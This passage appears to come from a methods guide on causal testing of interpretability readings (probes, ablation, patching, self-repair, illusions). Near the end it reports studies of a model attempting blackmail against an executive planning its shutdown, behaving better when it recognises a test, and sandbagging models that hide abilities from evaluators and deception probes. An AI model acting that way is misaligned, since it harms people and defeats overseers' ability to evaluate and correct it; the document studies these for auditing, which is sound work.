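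*Refit the Probe* instead removed directions until new probes failed, as in amnesic probing. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant in the single-direction test.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) argues for steering on similar grounds. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, probably because other features carried the same information. Pushing along the feature's direction can still reveal an effect, but a strong push may also produce effects the feature never has in normal use.

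In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active when a question concerns a person or film the model doesn't know. Steering with this feature at about twice the length of the residual stream vector makes the model decline to answer almost every question about unknown subjects. But when Che and Li set the feature to values it takes on real questions, the model's behaviour barely changed. They confirmed that the test could detect an effect by running it on a refusal direction, where it found one.

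Tiwari and colleagues used ablation, which suits a claim about what the model relies on. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect them. Removing the 16 features high on both lists reproduced two thirds of that effect. Other directions may carry the same information, so the 18 per cent does not measure how much the model relies on truth overall.

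### Test both necessity and sufficiency

In a necessity test, the inspector starts from a run that shows the behaviour, changes the component, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. In a sufficiency test, the inspector starts from a run without the behaviour, inserts the component's value from a run that shows the behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

The two tests can disagree about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that drives the output and takes its input from A and B.

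| How C works | Break A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
| C needs only one of A and B | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |

An inspector who ran only one test would miss A in one of these circuits.

A positive result from a single test is weak evidence as well. A component can pass a necessity test because the model depends on it for everything. The massive activations in LLaMA2 would pass for almost any task, although their variation between texts has no measurable effect. Sufficiency tests are easy to pass for components late in the network. Copying the whole final vector from a run that answers "Paris" will make any other run answer "Paris", but this doesn't show how the model found the answer. Even in the small "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the second-layer neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the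 neuron's value already includes the earlier head's contribution.

Che and Li express the results of both tests as shares of a natural difference. Suppose a model declines 60 per cent of questions about unknown people and 10 per cent of questions about known ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. If copying a feature's value from an "unknown" question into a matched "known" one raises the rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the feature reproduces 5/50, or 10 per cent, of the difference. If copying in the other direction lowers the rate from 60 to 40 per cent, removing the feature's usual value eliminates 20/50, or 40 per cent, of the difference.

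This asymmetry occurs in real models. Che and Li studied a direction that separates known from unknown subjects. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, inserting its value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma, removal had the stronger effect. They therefore add a rescue test. They disturb an earlier part of the model, restore the feature's normal value later in the model, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. This test can reveal a feature whose removal has little effect because other features carry the same information.

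Few mechanisms pass every test. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues only removed features, so their results can show that some answers depend on those features, but not that the features are enough to determine an answer.

### Choose the replacement value

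A model has no blank value for a component, so an inspector who removes a component's value has to replace it with another. The usual choices are zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning to the model. They prefer values from a matched prompt, which tend to keep the activations closer to normal.

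Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on a single scale. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the statement is true. Replacing a component's value with v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component the other prompt's value.

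Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on this prompt and 1 on its partner, so that m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to 1 gives a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives −2, which goes beyond the value for the opposite statement. If the two values were 10 and 9.8, setting it to zero would give a dose of −99. An inspector who sets the same neuron to zero on every prompt is therefore running a different experiment on each one. Setting the neuron to its average gives a dose near zero overall, but the dose can be far from zero for individual pairs. Using the value from the matched prompt always gives −1. Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly with True/False answers in four models, including the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used. They also ran a smaller test on how GPT-2 small completes sentences with a name.

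An inspector who wants to remove a direction without disturbing its usual level can use the version in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026):

h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Here μ is the average activation and d is a direction of length 1. If h is (7, 2), μ is (6, 0) and d is (1, 0), the result is (6, 2). Setting the component along d to zero would give (0, 2), which changes h by 7 instead of 1.

The choice of replacement value matters most when an inspector keeps a few components and replaces all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only components found by a lens. The model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the rest were set to zero, but only 3 per cent when they took values from other inputs. Zero did better because it also removed components that normally make the prediction less likely. In other experiments the choice hardly matters. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked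 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall, and the same feed-forward block came first whether the replacement values were zero, average or swapped.

Tiwari and colleagues set features to zero, which is a more natural value for a sparse feature than for an ordinary neuron because a sparse feature is inactive on most inputs. But if some of the features were active on nearly every prompt and always pushed the answer towards "True", removing them would change answers even though they carried no information about the particular statement. Setting the features to their average across the prompts would have tested this.

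### Choose what to measure

Both method papers recommend the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It ignores changes that raise both logits equally, and it shows partial effects, which probabilities distort. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 27 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 5 to 7 adds less than one percentage point.

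Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after they changed the prompt, so no component could lower it by more than that. They found a head that works against the right name only when they measured the logit difference instead.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve even when an intervention restores no information. If the right answer has a logit of 2 and the wrong one 6, the difference is −4. Damage that brings both logits to 0 raises the difference to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

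They find accuracy and similar yes-or-no measures better for confirming a result than for finding one, since a component can matter a lot without changing which answer the model ranks first. Tiwari and colleagues counted a change only when the model switched between "True" and "False". Removing the 16 shared features changed no answers in two of their twelve categories of statement. The features may be irrelevant there, or removing them may have shifted the logits too little to change the answer. Reporting the average logit shift alongside the switches would distinguish these cases.

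They also measured how removing the probe-only features affected the probe's reading. The reading shifted a lot, which shows that the removal had substantially changed the activations. Since few answers changed despite this, the model must have depended on those features much less than the probe did.

### Add matched controls

Removing anything from a model may do some harm, and removing more usually does more harm. In the headline result from Tiwari and colleagues, removing a set of 54 shared features changed 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features. The results were closer together when every set had 16 features and the figures were averaged over five repetitions.

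| 16 features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Highest on the probe's list | 6.1% |
| Highest on the model's list | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The shared features still had twice the effect of the features most aligned with the probe, but not four times. Equal numbers of features can also disturb the activation by different amounts. The probe's top 16 made up 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, and the shared features only 5.7 per cent. The smaller disturbance changed more answers, which strengthens the result.

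The random set is a much weaker control. Most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random removals barely changed the model's output probabilities. A better control would use random features that are active on these prompts and whose removal changes the activation by the same amount.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of an informative random control. Before any change, the model gave a kind of reply that the paper calls a "derail" on 21 of 50 prompts in one half of the data and 23 of 50 in the other. Removing the direction under test cut these counts to 9 and 5. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 replies, so it did affect the model, but it left 19 and 23 derails.

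Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match their random controls in both the number and the type of components, and subtract the damage the control does:

necessity = (accuracy after removing the control − accuracy after removing the circuit) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy is 90 per cent, removing the control lowers it to 80 per cent, and removing the circuit lowers it to 35 per cent, then necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

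A circuit can score high without being specific to its task. Across six tasks and five models, one common method found circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered much more than random components for most tasks. But removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuit for a different task. A second method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Many tasks depend on much of what these circuits contain, which a comparison with random components cannot reveal. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, though they varied a lot between examples of the same task. An inspector who claims to have found the component for deception should therefore also test how removing it affects unrelated tasks.

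Two other controls take little extra work. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) runs the intervention code without changing any values, which catches programming errors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) also removes a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If removing that direction changed the behaviour, the method would probably be disturbing the model generally.

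### Check that the model still works

A broken model may produce the predicted answer by accident. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) took a model that labels the emotion in images and steered it towards fear. As the steering grew stronger, the share of images labelled as fear rose from 5 to 13, then 18, then 60 per cent. But the model's balanced accuracy (chance is about 0.25) fell from 0.61 to 0.34 and 0.37 at the two strongest settings. The model was labelling more images as fearful with less regard for what they showed, which the share of fear labels alone would not reveal.

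Tiwari and colleagues required the model to keep answering "True" or "False", and it did so every time. This shows that the answers didn't change because the model had started producing nonsense. The test is weak, though, because a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. They also checked that the removals only slightly changed the probabilities of possible next words. An inspector could also test the altered model on questions unrelated to the reading.

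### Use new data and fix the pass mark first

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by how strongly they affected the model's answers, so testing them on the same statements could exaggerate their effect. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Shared features still had a larger effect than probe-only features, but the gap of 3.7 points is much smaller than 27 against 6. Inspectors should quote the smaller gap, because it was measured on statements that were not used to choose the features.

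Repeated runs of one question do not count as separate evidence. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* used five conversations per question, so it estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping each group of five together.

The inspector should settle the remaining choices, such as how many features to remove, before running the final test. Otherwise they could pick the number that gives a strong effect or a weak one. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared features, 13 per cent of answers changed. The proportion rose to 27 per cent with 54 features removed and 31 per cent with 96, but fell to 10 per cent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect.

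For the reading of the Gemma probe, the inspector might write: "On new statements, removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe will change at least 10 per cent of answers, and at least three times as many as removing randomly chosen active features that disturb the activation equally. At least 95 per cent of answers will remain valid." These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they should reflect how large an effect random components can have. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), three randomly chosen heads scored about 0.4 in absolute value on the study's measure of patching effects. Without the random comparison, a score of that size might have looked like a discovery. The researchers fixed their criteria before collecting each stage's data and reported that their search for a small circuit had failed.

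### How far the Gemma result goes

The experiment shows that the features most aligned with this probe are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the model, but it does not show that the probe is useless for finding them. The mistake was to select features by direction alone and ignore how active they were. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which takes activity into account, removing 16 of them changed 17.6 per cent of answers, more than removing the shared features did.

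It also does not show that the shared features control honesty, because they seem to support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the removal did not make the model tell the truth. The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, but the rates of change also differed: 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" answers.

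These results cover one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Even within that task, the effect ranged from 24 per cent of answers for Spanish–English translations to none for negated statements about inventors. A probe for deception in open conversation would need its own test.

### The cheapest test for each reading

An inspector who has little time should start with the test most likely to prove the reading wrong. This test needs only a changed prompt for an attention map, access to the activations for size and lens readings, and both access and some retraining for a probe. The test is still necessary when a reading produces clear words. Ahmad and colleagues found components whose weights clearly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", but which had no effect on the model's verdict or worked against it.

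A failed prediction counts against the reading at the place and on the inputs tested, since the model may use the same information elsewhere.

| Reading and claim | Cheapest test that could refute it | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight: this word mattered | Replace the word, and any other copies of its information, with neutral text. Do the same for words with low weights. | The output changes no more than it does for the low-weight words. |
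| Size: this quantity explains the response to this input | Set the quantity to its average at comparable positions in other texts. | The output stays about the same. |
| Lens: the model uses this concept to reach its answer | Swap the word's direction with that of a similar word, such as "spider" for "ant", and ask a question whose answer depends on the concept. | The answer changes no more often than after equally large changes in random directions. |
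| Probe: the model uses this property | Remove directions until a newly trained probe fails, then remove equally many random directions in a separate run. | Both removals do about the same small amount of damage. |

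## How a causal test can itself mislead

An inspector can run a causal test correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Removing a component the model relies on may barely change the output, and patching along a direction the model never uses may change it a lot. Inspectors can usually detect these errors, but often need a measurement that the basic test leaves out.

### When later components make up for the loss

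A small change after ablating a component doesn't always mean that the component did little, though inspectors normally read it that way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top word, then found the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation also spoils the input to later layers.

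When researchers removed one attention layer from the model, later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer further on often raised the same word's logit more than before, which the researchers compare to the Hydra growing new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top word's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so an inspector who looked only at the output would have seen about 30 per cent of the layer's direct effect. Dropout, which makes a network practise working with missing units, can't be the cause here because this model was trained without it, though some researchers had attributed such compensation to it.

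Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. The rest of the model might compensate for a head at one token and not at the next, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit of the right word. An inspector therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

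Some of this repair comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the final vector by about 2 per cent. The rescaling step divides by the vector's length, so it enlarges what remains by about 2 per cent. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, and the loss looks like 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

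The sign of compensation is a large direct effect with a small total effect. An inspector who finds this should measure the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation, then remove the original component together with the later ones whose effects grew. If the behaviour now breaks, the first result was a false negative. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for a model's main components, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Components near the cut-off could still be wrongly included or excluded.

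### Repair, or a counterweight that was always there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in "self-repair", the later component was usually working all along, although the term suggests that it starts working only when another component fails. The distinction matters in the earlier example of erasure, where a component adds 2 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Two quite different circuits would give that result.

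| Later component | Logit in a normal run | Logit with the first component at half strength | Logit with the first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterweight that always subtracts 70 per cent of what the first component adds | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 |
| A backup that adds 1.4 only when the first component is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 |

The ablation was correct in the counterweight case, because the first component's net effect was only ever 0.6. In the backup case, the component supplied the whole 2, and the ablation did not show most of that contribution.

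Ahmad and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by changing a component in steps. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on a True/False verdict. They moved these neurons along their dose scale, from +1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). At each dose λ, they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. Its contribution followed a straight line:

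contribution = baseline + γλ

The slope γ is fixed, and it is negative for a counterweight. A component that switched on only after the signal had gone would produce a bend instead of a straight line. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

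This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But a straight line alone can't distinguish the two rows of the table, because a backup could also step in gradually, adding 0.7 for every 1 that the first component loses. The later component's contribution in the normal run does distinguish them. Some of the components opposed the verdict in that run, as the argument requires, while others did almost nothing. The experiments also cover only one kind of question and a single answer token, and the researchers had picked components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

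They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text usually shortens the final vector, while swapping a neuron's value for the one from a matched statement may not.

### Damage from values the model never produces

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance or mislead inspectors about why it matters. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put a model into an internal state that no input could produce. The model never encountered such a state in training, so its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. LLaMA2's massive activations are an example, because the model fails when they are set to zero but not when they are set to their average.

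The sign that a causal test is misleading is damage that depends heavily on the replacement value. If setting a component to zero breaks the behaviour but replacing it with values from matched prompts doesn't, the inspector has no evidence that the model uses the information. Changing the component in steps also helps, because damage that starts only outside the natural range points to fragility. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were linear only within that range and levelled off beyond it.

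Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero as a replacement, since it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most, or holding the rescaling factor at its normal value during the ablation. They also suggest path patching, which sends the altered value only along a chosen route to later components and leaves the other routes unchanged.

### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Activation patching can mislead even though its values come from a real run, which makes it seem safer than ablation. Patching along a single direction combines part of one run with the rest of another, and the combination may be unnatural. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

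The calculation is the same as in the swap for testing a probe. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers read it, and a value of 1 would make the model answer "Paris". The activations are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum prompt.

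Patching the first coordinate does nothing because no layer reads it, and patching the second does nothing because it is the same in both runs. But suppose we patch along the diagonal between them, v = (0.71, 0.71). The activations' components along v are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1). This changes the Colosseum activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch has used a difference in the first coordinate, which no layer reads, to give the second coordinate a value that the model never normally produces. An inspector who saw only the new answer would conclude that the model stores the landmark along v.

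This can easily happen in feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 internal units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the block cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a name-completion task. The model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and that John gave something away, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. They used an automatic search to find the direction in one block that best made the model behave as if the first two names were swapped. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a share of the original logit difference.

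| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

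Patching the whole block did not move the model towards the wrong name, but patching a single direction inside it did, and most of that effect vanished without the part of the direction that the block's output ignores. These two results are the signs of the illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so patching along a direction is not always misleading. The concept swaps used to test lenses and probes also patch along a direction, so an inspector should check them in the same way.

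### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, replied to this criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" because they regard these results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the check can reject a direction that is clearly correct.

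Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It copies an input *x* into three hidden units as (x, 0, x), then computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0, so the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and an inspector patches in the third unit from a run where it was 5, the output becomes 5. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the part of the third unit's direction that lies along those weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2), counts as connected to the output. When Wu and colleagues patched along this part alone, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect. The proposed standard therefore makes the third unit's direction look like an illusion, even though it is the correct one.

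The 20 per cent figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction, which combines the first two units, also gives 5 after this treatment. The check therefore can't tell the two apart in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. The check can be more informative in a real feed-forward block, where hundreds of dimensions affect the output instead of one.

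Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. They point out that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial if the model hardly preferred one name over the other. That objection doesn't apply here, because the average logit difference was about 3.5. A reduction of 46.7 per cent therefore takes the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

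Wu and colleagues' objection to a further experiment, on facts, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a search will nearly always find some direction that inserts the second answer, and that a direction should have to work on examples not used in the search.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves, it changed about 70 per cent of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4 per cent when applied to the feed-forward block, so they too concluded that the block holds almost no information about the names' positions. Their experiments also show how the search can produce a false negative. It changed about 48 per cent of answers when applied to the combined output of one layer's attention heads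 but none when applied to any single head, so an inspector who tested the heads one at a time would have wrongly ruled out the whole layer.

### A search that can explain a random network

Searching for a direction is part of a method called causal abstraction. The inspector proposes a simple algorithm, matches each variable to a part of the network, and swaps the values of those parts between runs. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the inspector concludes that the network works like the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that these methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

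A causal test can mislead if the inspector puts no limit on how complicated the map between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables can be. Suppose the proposed algorithm checks whether two words are the same and then uses the result to choose an answer. A layer with random weights hasn't been trained to compare words, but it may hold a scrambled copy of both. A sufficiently complicated map could unscramble the words, compare them, swap the result with the one from another run, and write back an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The test would succeed because the map, rather than the layer, ran the algorithm. The same kind of error occurs when a powerful probe learns its task from the labels, but evidence from an intervention looks much stronger.

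The test result becomes informative again if the inspector restricts the map so that it can't perform the computation itself. One common restriction allows only linear maps, which can pick out directions in the activations but generally can't compare two words unless the layer has already done most of the comparison. This restriction assumes that the model stores the result of the comparison linearly, and a linear search will miss it if the model stores it in a more complicated form.

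A linear map can also fit by chance when there are few examples, as in the experiment with a single pair of facts. The inspector should run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network and test both results on new examples. If the random copy scores about as well, the match is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

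An intervention can also locate something correctly and still be a poor guide to what to do next. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a common way to locate facts in a model. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the normal activations a few layers at a time. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.92 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers brings the answer back, those layers are assumed to carry the fact.

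Tracing results can be a poor guide to where to edit a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in a feed-forward block so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work better at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

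One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They conclude that where a model carries a fact and where to edit it are different questions. Tracing finds where the model carries the fact during a run, but an edit at another layer can still override it.

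Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction has nearly the same effect as a small weight change of the kind ROME makes, which suggests that an edit, like a patch, could work by opening an unused pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. An inspector who wants to confirm a location by editing it should make the same edit at several other layers. If it works equally well there, its success doesn't confirm the location.

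### An average that describes only some of the inputs

Most causal tests report an average over many prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short informal post, points out that this average may hold for only part of the data. If an intervention raises a score by 3 on 60 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average is a gain of 1, even though no prompt had a gain of 1.

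The *Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* post gives two examples from its author's research. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for completing sentences with the right name, but it was active only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The overall result hid that the feature played no part in the other order. In the second, a model's answers to questions about gun rights rose smoothly on average as steering grew stronger, but a significant fraction of the answers moved the opposite way.

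A wide spread of results around the average is the warning sign, and the post recommends always reporting the spread. It doesn't show which prompts differ or why, so the inspector still has to plot the individual effects and compare groups of prompts. Someone who tries enough groupings will find one that seems to matter by chance, so the inspector should choose the groups in advance, for example by the order of the names, or confirm a grouping on new prompts. The inspector should also plot the individual effects and compare groups when the average is near zero, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel.

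### Removing a suspicion or removing the words for it

Steering results can also be hard to interpret when a model writes long answers. The intervention may change the early text, which becomes part of the model's input and may then change its later behaviour. A safety experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how hard it can be to distinguish this effect from a change in the model's internal reasoning.

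Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day, so the model could blackmail the executive. Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". To test whether this apparent suspicion affected the model's behavior, they removed the lens directions for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the change.

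| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. They don't claim it was the only cause, since the altered model still refused to blackmail in 93 per cent of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

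A more ordinary explanation is that the change mainly stopped the model from writing certain words. The lens defines each direction by its effect on the chance of producing a word, so removing the directions for "fake" and "testing" should make those words rarer whatever the model has recognised. A model that has just written "this is clearly a test of my ethics" will probably behave well. Without that sentence, its reasoning may go differently, even if its internal assessment of the scenario hasn't changed. Banning the same words from the output might have had a similar effect.

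The normal runs offer some evidence against this explanation. In 29 per cent of them, or about 52 runs, the model did not say that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. If leaving out those words were enough to produce the altered model's blackmail rate of 7 per cent, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs. But these runs may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they may come mostly from versions of the scenario that offer less temptation. The comparison makes it more likely that the intervention changed something besides the wording, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from the wording.

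An inspector could separate the two explanations with three more experiments. The first would ban the words from the output and leave the activations alone. The second would remove the directions only while the model reads the emails, then have the altered and normal models continue from the same written reasoning. If the altered model still blackmails more often, differences in the earlier text can't be the reason. The third would remove directions for an equal number of unrelated words, to check that the blackmail doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

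## Deciding what a reading may support in an audit

An auditor can't run every test on every reading and doesn't always need to, because different uses of a reading require different evidence. Suppose a probe for deception gives a high score while a model writes to a customer. The auditor could read that conversation more closely, install the probe as an alarm, or tell the developer that whatever the probe measures causes the model to lie. If the score is low in every conversation, the auditor might also be tempted to certify the model as honest.

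| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This is worth investigating | The reading and an account of how the auditor came to pick it out |
| This detects the behaviour on a stated kind of data | Error rates on new examples of that kind, compared with those of a detector that sees only the text |
| This causes the behaviour | An intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, with matched controls and new inputs |
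| The behaviour is absent | A measured rate at which the method finds the behaviour in models known to have it, and behavioural tests that also find nothing |

### When a monitor only has to predict

Requiring a causal test for every reading would rule out some useful monitors. A barometer predicts storms, although moving its needle does not change the weather. Similarly, a probe could warn of deception by reading a by-product that the model never uses. In Huang and Chang's counting model, probes read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

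Such monitors can work well in practice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on a large, varied dataset to detect statements that a model believes to be false. On long agent tasks designed to test for sabotage, the best probes outperformed monitors that had no access to the model's activations and cost orders of magnitude more to run. The paper deliberately avoids defining deception by the model's intentions. A high score therefore supports the claim that the model said something it believes is false, which may be enough for an alarm, but it doesn't support a claim about why the model said it.

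The argument holds as long as the monitor runs on the kind of data on which its errors were measured. It becomes much weaker when the inputs change, because the reading may no longer be linked to the behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this under adversarial conditions. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation. A red team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models using transcripts, prompts and deception probes.

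The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes had given high scores to a sandbagger called Cedar on many tests, though the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. But the probes also fired on double negatives and repeated answer options in other models, and the team found no clean way to correct for this. As a result, it did not trust the probes enough to act on them and failed to identify Cedar as a sandbagger.

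The team needed error rates on more varied honest text. Even if a causal test had shown that Cedar used the information the probe read, the probe would still have fired on double negatives elsewhere. The team had compared one benign model's scores with scores from a small set of ordinary conversations, and the model looked suspicious. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more diverse set.

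The blue team ran one check that any user of a probe could copy. It told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as the test results fell. The score did not rise for Oak, the other sandbagger, so the team rightly disregarded that probe.

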